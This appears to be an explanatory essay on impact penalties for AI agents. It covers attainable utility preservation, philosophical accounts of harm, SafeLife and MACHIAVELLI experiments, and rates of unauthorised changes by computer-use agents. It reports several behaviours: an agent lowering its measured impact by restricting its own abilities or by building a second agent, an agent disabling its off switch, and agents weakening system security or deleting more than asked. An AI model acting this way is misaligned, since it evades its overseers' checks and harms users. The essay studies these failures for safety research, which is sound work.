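The robot starts seven squares from the red button, comes within three squares of it while passing the side passage, and ends seven squares away. Its attainable utility rises from 0.48 to 0.73 and falls back to 0.48. AUP penalizes both increases and decreases, so the penalties total about 0.50.

Now suppose the robot can first disable its own ability to move south for the next 12 steps, without using up any time. The soonest it could reach the red button is then 15 steps away, 12 to wait and 3 to walk, so its attainable utility drops to $0.9^{15}$, or 0.21, and it incurs a single penalty of 0.27. It incurs no more penalties as it walks east, first towards the side passage and then away from it, because its distance from the passage no longer matters when it has to wait for the block to end anyway.

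| What the robot does | Reward | Total penalty | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walks to the blue button | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Blocks its southward movement, then walks to the blue button | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The robot would give up as much as 0.23 for the block, although it never planned to go south. The block changes the robot's measured impact but not its walk or its effect on the corridor.

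The starting-state and initial inaction baselines don't prevent this. In both, the robot stays where it began, seven steps from the red button. It could avoid every penalty by ensuring that the button always took exactly seven steps to reach, however close the robot stood, so it would give something up for a restriction that had this effect.

The deviation measure causes the problem. Attainable utility and relative reachability both depend on what the agent is able to do, so an agent can change the measured deviation by changing its own abilities. A measure that recorded only whether a vase was intact would give the robot no reason to reduce its abilities.

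One can dispute the word "inconsistent". If each state's description includes whether the block is on, AUP is an ordinary reward function, and the robot is following a consistent plan that begins with switching on the block. But the robot behaves the same way under either description, and a designer who wanted the penalty to reflect effects on the world has the same problem.

An agent might also keep its measured impact low by having another agent act for it. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes an agent that builds a second agent and then does nothing, so events always match the stepwise baseline while the second agent pursues the reward without restriction. Rollouts could penalise the first agent for building the second, but participants in the discussion disagree about whether the penalty would be large enough to prevent this.

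## Outcomes that would have happened anyway

An agent can build a second agent to bring about an outcome, then stand idle while it happens. In other cases, the outcome would have happened even if the agent had done nothing. Suppose a robot knocks over a vase one second before a cat would have. Compared with a world in which the robot stood still, the vase breaks one second earlier, so the robot's measured impact is close to zero.

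Philosophers have long debated this comparison as a definition of harm. According to the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms you if and only if you would have been better off, on balance, without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, takes the baseline to be the closest possible world in which the event doesn't occur, which is roughly the world that otherwise differs least from ours. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, argues against this account but calls it probably the most widely held.

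### Why the account is popular

The account explains how an event can harm someone and still leave her well off. If you win the lottery and a thief takes half the money, you are still rich, but you would have been twice as rich without the thief. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) use this example against accounts such as Elizabeth Harman's, in which harming people means causing them something bad in itself, such as pain, disease or death. Comparing an event with what would otherwise have happened also suggests why death belongs on Harman's list, and why it is usually worse at 20 than at 95.

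Matthew Hanser proposed a different rival account, on which people are harmed when they lose some of a basic good or are prevented from gaining it. Richens and colleagues object that we can use this account to identify a patient's loss, but not to determine whether the doctor or the disease caused it. With the counterfactual account, we can separate the two by considering how the patient would have done without the doctor. Unlike felt impact on Turner's account, harm measured this way doesn't shrink when people expect it.

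The philosopher Ben Bradley also set out the account's advantages, as Hanna notes, but then rejected it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes his verdict that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it. He found two problems especially serious: pre-emption and the difference between harming someone and failing to benefit them. Justin Klocksiem responds to both, along with three other objections, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012).

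### A second killer was waiting

In Bradley's example of pre-emption, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body and would have killed him. Without the heart attack he would have lived only a millisecond longer, so on the counterfactual account it did him practically no harm. An assassin who shoots you just before her rival does could likewise claim to have done you practically no harm, and the rival could claim to have done none because you were already dead.

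The verdict on Batman is easier to accept if we ask what he had reason to want. A pill that prevented the heart attack would have been worthless to him that day, because the cannonball was already on its way. But this doesn't make the verdict on the assassin easier to accept, since we want to know what she did to you as well as what you could have gained if she had stayed at home.

Neil Feit defends the account by appealing to plural harm, in which several events together harm someone although none does alone. Batman would have lived if neither the heart attack nor the cannonball had occurred, so the pair harmed him. But this counts the cannonball as part of what harmed him, just like the heart attack, even though the cannonball did nothing to him.

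Other philosophers replace the counterfactual with causation, so that harming someone means causing them harm. On this view, the heart attack harmed Batman because it caused his death, even if something else was about to kill him. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022), in *Causal Accounts of Harming*, grant that this view seems well equipped to handle the counterfactual account's main problems, but they have also raised several difficulties for it. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, prefer to define harm as a negative influence on well-being.

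Eli Pitcovski suggests measuring an event's harm by the good and bad states it explains. Risberg, Carlson and Johansson (2024), in *Pitcovski's explanation-based account of harm*, ask whether an event can explain the absence of something good only if the good thing would have existed without the event. If so, Batman's heart attack doesn't explain why he isn't alive, because he would have died anyway, and pre-emption is again a problem for the account. If not, Pitcovski needs to say what explanation requires. Anyone who replaces the counterfactual comparison with "causes" or "influences" faces much the same question.

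### Two causes at once

In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther describe a case of overdetermination in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a window, and either rock alone would have broken it. Similarly, suppose two factories poison your well at the same moment, and either dose alone would have ruined it. You would have been no better off if only one factory had poisoned the well, so on the counterfactual account neither factory harmed you.

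The thief on the bus could reach your wallet only because his partner had stepped on your foot, so each of them counted as causing the whole loss. The factory case also involves two parties and a loss to you, but neither factory counts as causing any of that loss.

Plural harm is a better reply here than it was for Batman, because both factories put poison in the well. But it doesn't establish what either factory did to you, or how much each should pay. Philosophers haven't settled the matter, and *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2026) argues that they have overlooked the real significance of these cases.

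### A gift withheld

Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given them to him, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

One reply is that the right comparison depends on the situation. Alastair Norcross argued in 2005 that context determines which alternative we have in mind when we say that an act harmed someone. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, likewise proposes restricting the comparison to alternatives relevant to the question the situation raises. Carlson denies that appealing to context can save the comparative account.

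Beckers and colleagues show how much the circumstances matter by changing the gift to a tip. A waiter in the United States relies on tips and nearly always gets them, so it is natural to say that a customer who leaves nothing has harmed him. It isn't natural to say this in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The customer does the same thing in both restaurants, and either waiter would have been better off with a tip. The cases differ in what we treat as the default, which the counterfactual account, as usually stated, leaves out.

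### A default action

Richens and colleagues build the default into their definition, which they offer as the first statistical one. They compare what the agent did, $a$, with a default action, $\bar a$. For outcomes that can be listed, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $x$ is the context, $y$ is what happened, $y^*$ is what might have happened under the default action, and $U$ is how good each result is for the person affected. The formula averages over what the default might have led to, given everything that did happen, and counts only the cases where the person would have been better off. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

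The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. The default is no treatment, and the allergy is equally common among patients who would and wouldn't have recovered on their own.

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
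| --- | --- | --- |
| Would live either way | 50 | 40 |
| Live only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Would die either way | 20 | 10 |
| Die only because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Total survivors | 80 | 80 |

Both treatments save 30 more patients than no treatment does. Treatment 1 benefits 30 patients and harms none, while Treatment 2 benefits 40 and harms 10. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between an action and the default. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments, although Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently prefer the first.

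To make an agent share that preference, they subtract a penalty:

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

If survival is worth 1 and $\lambda$ is 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7. This has the same form as an impact penalty, except that it counts only changes for the worse and measures them by how much they matter to a person.

Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. With $\lambda$ at 100, the best daily dose fell from 19.3 mg to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the average improvement in symptoms by only 2 per cent. Those figures rely on the model's assumption about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which no trial can check directly.

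The basic formula still gives the wrong answer about pre-emption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues therefore allow a path-specific version, which measures Alice's effect on Bob while ignoring her effect on Eve. It removes Alice's theft but still assumes that Eve stole nothing, as actually happened. Bob keeps his clubs in that comparison, so Alice's theft counts as harm.

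Someone has to decide when to use the path-specific measure. Richens and colleagues describe a case in which Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach them, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have the same causal structure, but they want to say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. They use the path-specific measure for the theft and the ordinary one for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob only to prevent the torture. A formula based only on causes and outcomes can't make that choice, since the choice depends on why Alice acted.

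### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues try to cover all these cases with one definition. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome leaves the person below a default level of utility, $d$.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition relies on a theory of actual causation developed by Halpern. To test whether one event caused another, we change the first event and may hold some other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, the heart attack also harmed him. Robin's default is having no new golf clubs, so he doesn't fall below it and Batman hasn't harmed him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new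 clubs every season, his default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn this into an amount. For each better outcome $o'$ that the person missed because of the act, they calculate

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\big)$$

where $u(o)$ is the utility of what happened, and they take the largest result. On this measure, Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent, where Richens and colleagues had 0 and 10.

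The new figures appear to come from the patient groups in the table. Treatment 1 leaves 20 patients in 100 to die of the disease, and 16 of them have no allergy, so Treatment 2 would have saved them. Treatment 2 kills 20, all of whom count, including four who would have died whatever the doctor did. A plain counterfactual comparison would leave those four out. In an expanded version from 2026, Beckers and colleagues still object that Richens's team compares each treatment only with no treatment, when the doctor could have given the other treatment.

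Richens and colleagues reply that doctors don't normally call a medicine harmful because a different one would have worked better. They also think that judging harm by actual causation leads to finding harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning in a river watched by two enemy sharpshooters. One will shoot the soldier if his officer tries to save him, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. By actual causation, the officer harmed the soldier, because the soldier would have lived if the officer had attempted the rescue and the first sharpshooter had still not fired. But the first sharpshooter would have fired at any attempt, so no rescue could have succeeded.

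Measuring harm against a default level of well-being, $d$, can also make failing to help someone count as harming them. Suppose Eve robs Bob, and she wouldn't have dared if Alice had given him her golf club. For the robbery to count as harm, $d$ must be higher than Bob's well-being after it. But then Alice also harmed Bob by keeping her club. Richens and colleagues can avoid this result by treating keeping the club as Alice's default action. A robot penalised for harm measured against $d$ would have a reason to protect anyone about to fall below that level, even from their own choices. It would interfere much as an agent with a starting-state baseline does, though only to prevent losses.

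### A baseline that moves

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise a different objection to the counterfactual account, that it allows an act that harms you to leave you better off than one that would have benefited you. Suppose Ann takes a job in Paris worth 10 to her, when she would otherwise have taken one in Rome worth 12. Her choice harmed her. Suppose also that if she had taken a job in Oslo worth 5, her alternative would have been unemployment, worth 0. The Oslo job would then have benefited her, though it is worth half as much as the Paris job. In *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits* (2022), Feit replies that plural harm defeats the objection. Using unemployment as a fixed baseline would also remove the reversal, since both jobs are better than unemployment and the Paris job is better by more.

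Sawant and Stensrud (2025) found a related problem in medicine. In *Counterfactual Harm*, they imagine three ways of treating people with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease.

| Treatment | Results |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
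| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics, 1/6 recover without side effects |

The results, ranked from worst to best, are death, extensive resistance, resistance to weak antibiotics, latent infection, recovery with side effects and full recovery. At most half of patients do worse on strong antibiotics than they would untreated, and at most half do worse on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A clinic that compares each new treatment with its current one could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though between two thirds and five sixths of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

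This happens because the rule counts how many people do worse but not how much worse, and because the baseline moves each time the clinic changes its practice. If the clinic always compared with no treatment, each option would have a single score, so the ranking couldn't be circular. Resetting an agent's baseline at every step carries a similar risk if the deviation measure ignores the size of the losses.

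Sawant and Stensrud's other objection applies even with a fixed baseline. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so a trial gives the survival rate in each group but not how many patients died who would otherwise have lived. In trials, both of Richens and colleagues' treatments would show 80 per cent survival, against 50 per cent without treatment. Those figures are compatible with a treatment that kills nobody who would have lived, or with one that kills 20 of every 100 patients who would have lived. To choose between these, a researcher needs to know how the treatment works.

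Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition they call interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than the existing treatment's. A trial can measure this, and the ranking of treatments can't contain a cycle once someone has fixed the utilities. However, this definition rates Treatments 1 and 2 as exactly equal. Anyone who thinks it matters whether the drug or the disease killed the patient has to accept assumptions that a trial can't test.

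Researchers in reinforcement learning still use the counterfactual version. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions and defines the harm rate of the one that is better on average as the proportion of people who would have done better with the other. The aim is to avoid overly aggressive policies that raise the average outcome while harming some people.

### What a designer should penalise

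A penalty is meant to change what an agent does, while a judgement of responsibility may come long after anyone can change the outcome. This is a reason to penalise the measured difference in most cases. If the cat is about to break the vase anyway, penalising the robot for breaking it saves nothing and may stop the robot from doing something useful. The penalty should deter the robot from breaking a vase that would otherwise have survived.

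Penalising what the agent directly causes can make things worse. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, while its driver, Bob, is allowed ten seconds to take over. The car swerves into the safety fence and injures him. If no injury is worth 1 to Bob, the injury from the fence 0.5 and the injury from a collision 0, then swerving left him 0.5 better off than doing nothing would have, so by that comparison it did him no harm. The path-specific measure ignores the collision that the swerve prevented. It gives a harm of 0.5 for swerving and none for doing nothing, so a car that minimised this direct harm would stay in its lane and crash.

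Beckers and colleagues deal with such cases by distinguishing harm from strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would have been no worse. The manufacturer can then admit that the car harmed Bob but say that the harm was justified. Bob can answer that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered round the obstacle. They disagree about which alternatives to count, and no measure of impact can settle that.

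The measured difference is a less safe guide when the agent itself predicts what would have happened anyway. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp, killing everyone in it, when rebels were about to attack. Suppose there are 100 refugees and the drone's model puts the chance that the rebels would have killed them all at 95 per cent. The expected difference from bombing the camp is then 5 deaths, although the bombing would directly kill 100 people. If the model is overconfident, this small expected difference could lead the drone to kill people who would have lived. Such a prediction is difficult to check from outside. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that observers can use an AI system's behaviour to put bounds on how harmful it believes a decision to be, compared with a baseline decision, but cannot infer this belief exactly.

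Overdetermination matters most to a designer who deploys many copies of one system. Suppose two robots each push a cabinet. In one case, either push alone would topple it, and in the other, it takes both. The designer can measure each robot's effect separately or treat the pair as a single agent.

| Comparison | Either push is enough | Both pushes are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One robot idle, the other still pushing | No impact for either robot | Full impact for each |
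| One robot idle or pushing, the other switched off | Full impact for each | No impact for either robot |
| Both idle or both pushing | Full impact | Full impact |

Only the last comparison detects the damage in both cases. It applies the idea of plural harm, which is usually criticized for not dividing the blame. That matters less here because the designer wants both robots to stop pushing. For copies that share a designer, the initial inaction baseline should therefore be a world in which none of them acts. This baseline can't cover systems that belong to somebody else, so if the robots came from two companies, the damage each one did could still be treated as something the other would have caused anyway.

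The task reward should account for an agent's failures to provide a benefit. A lifeguard robot that watches a swimmer drown has failed at its job, and its designer can address this by rewarding rescues. If the impact penalty counted every preventable loss, all the other robots on the beach would also have a duty to rescue swimmers.

That leaves acts such as killing and stealing, which most people would want an agent to avoid even when somebody else is about to do the same thing. A designer can penalise the direct harm from these acts, or forbid them unless a person authorises them. Such a rule needs a short list of forbidden acts, but it doesn't depend on the agent's forecast of what the rebels will do.

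## Whether impact penalties work outside small test worlds

An agent can't use an impact penalty until someone supplies a default action, a prediction of what follows from it, a deviation measure and a value for $\lambda$. In a gridworld, the programmer can supply all four. Doing nothing is one of five possible moves, the rules fit in a short program, and trying different values of $\lambda$ is easy. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) thought impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large environments that change on their own, and they built a game that could test such measures.

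### AUP in the SafeLife game

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A square lives, dies or comes to life at the next step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, and even simple patterns can develop chaotically. SafeLife adds an agent that can move, create or destroy living cells next to it, or do nothing. No cell can appear or die in the eight squares around the agent, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. The game has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds.

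Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used the game in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) to test attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goals. Their agents earned rewards for building grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. The levels also contained green patterns, which did not affect the reward. Turner and colleagues scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of a run with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted. This score used the initial inaction baseline, while AUP compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. The score could therefore register damage that the penalty had missed.

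In the gridworlds, the auxiliary goals gave a random reward to every state, which isn't practical with billions of states. In SafeLife, the agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect from different situations, and 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty.

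The agent learned these values from experience, so it didn't need a model of the game. It also didn't use inaction rollouts. In the gridworld tests, an AUP agent without rollouts disabled the off switch, and the SafeLife tasks didn't test for that behavior.

The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
| --- | --- | --- |
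| Build grey cells, few green cells | Higher | 28% of those without a penalty |
| Build grey cells, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% of the reward without a penalty | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The size of the benefit varied with the levels the agent happened to get. In a second set of runs on the first task, AUP earned 98 per cent of the reward and still caused just over half the side effects.

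Turner and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty for every cell that differed from the start of the level. In the three tasks where nothing moved on its own, this starting-state penalty protected the green cells about as well as AUP or better, but the agent earned less reward. The starting-state penalty treated every change alike, while AUP hardly penalised the agent for moving a crate it could put back. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with the starting-state penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. As in the gridworlds, the starting state was a reasonable baseline only where the agent caused all the changes.

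In the gridworlds, AUP needed about five auxiliary goals, and adding more reduced side effects. In SafeLife, one was enough, and four or eight did worse. Turner and colleagues suspected that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder for the agent to achieve, so the effect on any one goal is a fair measure of the effect on the rest. That would explain why one goal is enough but not why more do worse, which they left unexplained. Since the two environments gave opposite results, a designer has little basis for choosing how many goals to use in a new one.

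The penalty was also sensitive to $\lambda$. Turner and colleagues raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent learned the task before the penalty became strong. If the penalty is too strong too soon, the agent avoids it by doing nothing. With a final value of 0.5, the agent was more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

Most of these tests used levels the agent had trained on. Side effects increased when each run used a new level, though they stayed below those of an agent without a penalty. The agent could also do damage while it was learning, which doesn't matter in a game but would rule out training a household robot for five million steps among real vases.

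### Learning what inaction leads to

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, from the same year, instead proposed giving the agent a bonus for remaining able to do later tasks that an idle agent could also have done. To calculate the bonus exactly, the agent has to know what would have happened if it had been idle, and how quickly it could reach every possible goal from every state.

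The researchers replaced both requirements with estimates. The agent recorded what happened whenever it did nothing, and used those records to predict how the world would have changed without its actions. Where it had never tried doing nothing, it assumed that nothing would change. This worked about as well as an exact model in the paper's small worlds. A neural network estimated how quickly the agent could reach a given goal, and the agent considered a sample of ten later tasks instead of all of them.

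*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* reports the average number of side effects per run or, for the sushi restaurant, the average number of interferences. The last two worlds are versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent can get boxes permanently stuck while collecting coins.

| World | No bonus | Exact bonus | Estimated bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi restaurant | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
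| Vase in the agent's path | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box that can get stuck in a corner | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

The exact method prevented every side effect in the worlds where it could run, but the world with three boxes was too large for it. The agent had to rely on the estimate there, and that was where the estimate was least reliable. It prevented only 65 per cent of side effects, compared with 88 per cent in the vase world. Four small worlds are too few to establish a trend.

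The researchers gave the bonus the largest weight that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or 90 per cent of it when they used the estimate. This rule doesn't require a hidden score for side effects, which Krakovna and colleagues had needed to tune $\lambda$ in their earlier gridworld experiments. But if the agent can earn the full reward only by breaking something, the rule produces a weight low enough to permit the breakage.

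The paper leaves the choice of default to others. It says that the right default may not be obvious, and that switching an agent off is hard to represent as a policy when the agent has no no-op action. The agent also has to try inaction to learn what it leads to. It can do this repeatedly without harm in a gridworld, but a self-driving car that stopped steering on a motorway could crash.

### Whether the penalty needs to know what people care about

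Both methods are meant to avoid side effects without anyone specifying which ones matter. Armstrong and Holtman doubted that such a penalty could weigh a pedestrian's death against harm to a pigeon the way people do, and Krakovna accepted that the penalty would probably need some knowledge of what people value. Turner's method was based on the hope that protecting the agent's ability to pursue arbitrary goals would also protect most of what people care about.

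SafeLife is the best evidence for Turner's side. The agent destroyed far fewer green cells, even though nobody told it they mattered and its one auxiliary goal came from random exploration. But the score counted every green pattern equally. A harder test would have made one pattern worth a thousand times as much as another, with nothing in the game to mark the difference.

The green cells were also close enough to affect the agent's own prospects. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's auxiliary values may not reflect its distant effects, such as a vase smashed on the other side of the world.

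In his 2022 thesis, Turner suggests a compromise in which designers train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. When they give the agent a more ambitious task, they would use those skills as its auxiliary goals. It would then incur penalties for damaging vases, making messes and interfering with equipment, even though nobody had listed those side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* similarly proposes using human feedback to learn which later tasks are likely.

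Either approach would bring in some human priorities through the choice of tasks, but the resulting weights could still be badly wrong. Suppose an agent has learned to deliver parcels to a thousand customers. If it runs over and kills one of them, it loses a thousandth of its deliveries, and if it hits a pigeon, it loses none. The penalty is correctly higher for killing the customer, but it is about the same as it would be if the customer had moved away.

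### Adjusting λ after every mistake

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati let human priorities in more directly. They replace AUP's $Q$-values with scores from several evaluators, which can be smaller language models, simple rules or anything else that produces a number. If $q_i(s,a)$ is evaluator $i$'s score for action $a$ in state $s$, and $a_0$ is a default action, the deviation is

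$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i \big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The agent rates each action's usefulness as $U(s,a)$ and chooses the action with the highest $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$.

Suppose a character in a story needs a horse and can steal one, bargain for one or walk away. Walking away is the default. One evaluator assesses harm and another assesses honesty.

| Action | Usefulness | Harm score | Honesty score | Deviation from walking away |
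| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steal | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| Bargain | 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Walk away | 3 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.2, stealing scores highest, at 7.4 against 5.8 for bargaining. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, bargaining scores highest, at 5.5 against 5 for stealing. Once $\lambda$ reaches 3, the agent always walks away. Because the formula uses absolute values, it also penalises actions that the evaluators like better than the default. Rescuing a drowning child would probably score much higher than walking past, and the agent would be penalised for the difference. AUP similarly discourages a chemical plant from cleaning the air.

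After each action, the method observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and changes $\lambda$ accordingly:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will tolerate and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If both are 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and a step without a violation lowers it by 0.01, so nine such steps cancel one violation. The rule allows $\lambda$ to fall below zero, where it would reward departures from the default, so in one experiment Overman and Bayati reset negative values to zero.

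The designer no longer has to guess $\lambda$ but must choose $\alpha$, which is easier to interpret. The agent will tend to reach the allowed rate of violations, because $\lambda$ keeps falling until violations begin. A designer who wants no violations but sets $\alpha$ at 10 per cent to get useful work done should expect a violation rate of about 10 per cent.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to step $t$ is at most

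$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting value and $\bar\lambda$ is the value at which the agent always chooses the default. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it requires a default that never causes a loss. In the horse example, $\bar\lambda$ is 3. Starting from zero with $\eta$ at 0.1, the second term is about 0.31 after 100 steps and 0.003 after 10,000. The guarantee is strong for a system that makes thousands of similar decisions, and says little about the first hundred.

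### The text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which players often gain by behaving badly. At each step the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated about five possible actions for usefulness. Copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust.

These games have no option to do nothing, so the default was the action with the fewest ethical violations. Separate calls to Sonnet counted the violations using the benchmark's 13 categories, such as stealing and deception. The loss was the number of violations beyond the fewest possible at that step, so an agent with only bad options wasn't penalised for taking the least bad one. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

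| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates were close to their targets, but how much reward the agent lost depended on the game. With a 15 per cent target, it earned about as much as an agent with no penalty in *Hero of Kendrickstone* and about a fifth less in *Pendragon Rising*. In a separate test on programming tasks, the rate of unacceptable results also stayed within four percentage points of the target.

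The games are weaker evidence that evaluators can replace knowledge of what people care about. To find the default, the method needed a count of violations for every action before the agent chose one. A designer with those counts could forbid avoidable violations directly. The penalty would be more useful where nobody can count violations in advance, but then the designer would have to find the default another way and assume it was safe.

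The method also depends on feedback about when something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati show that late feedback weakens the guarantee only slightly if the delay has a fixed limit, but they acknowledge that reliable feedback is rare in many realistic settings. Unnoticed harm is worse than late feedback, because the rule records a loss of zero and lowers $\lambda$, which makes the agent less cautious.

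The results also depend on what the loss measures. Overman and Bayati compared their rule, which adjusts $\lambda$, with a fixed $\lambda$ in a gridworld where wildlife is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. When the two methods disturbed wildlife on about the same share of steps, the adjustable one earned more reward, 70 against 62. But in a pair of shorter, illustrative runs, the agent with the fixed $\lambda$ did 88 units of harm in summer and 19 in winter, while the agent with the adjustable $\lambda$ did 61 and 55. Over both seasons, the adjustable method did slightly more harm, 116 units against 107. Its loss recorded whether a step did any harm, not how much, so a large harm raised the loss no more than a small one.

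### Side effects of agents that use computers

Many AI agents now work on people's computers, where two of the four requirements are easier to meet than on a road. An agent can usually stop without causing an accident, and most files stay as they are if nobody touches them. It is harder to tell which changes are side effects and which are part of the task.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, studied unsafe actions by agents whose users had asked for nothing harmful. In one case, a user wanted an account with restricted access to a computer, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole machine, weakening security for everyone. In other cases, a vague request to tidy up led an agent to delete too much. Jones and colleagues conclude that the agents don't reliably preserve data, limit changes to what the task requires, or grant only the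 permissions needed.

An automatic judge rated the harm as high or critical in 9 to 10 per cent of the cases tried with Claude 4.5 Haiku. The researchers were looking for such failures, so the figure doesn't show how common they are in everyday use. Human reviewers confirmed about 80 per cent of the harmful cases they checked.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives rates for more ordinary office work. It describes 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, which 11 language models attempted once each. Its baseline isn't inaction. For every task, the researchers specified which changes the user had authorised, and a program counted any other change as a side effect:

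$$\text{side effects}=\text{changes made}\setminus\text{changes authorised}$$

The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs, and about half of those runs affected someone outside the organisation. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Task success was a poor predictor of this rate. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved the user's goal about 88 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 per cent.

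A penalty based on inaction would discourage only some of these mistakes. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a customer's email, and the agent earns 10 for doing so but loses 1 for each message it sends or record it changes. If it just answers the email, it gets 9. If it also comments on a related internal ticket, which nobody asked for, it gets 8, so it leaves the ticket alone. But the penalty for a reply is 1 whether it goes to the right customer or the wrong one.

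| Mistake | Example | Share of runs on tasks of this kind | Would a penalty based on inaction discourage it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing more than the user asked | Answering a customer and also commenting on an internal ticket | 11.0% | Yes |
| Setting off further effects | Moving a meeting and sending outside partners new invitations unasked | 6.5% | Yes |
| Acting on the wrong item | Replying to an older or similar-looking email | 7.8% | No |
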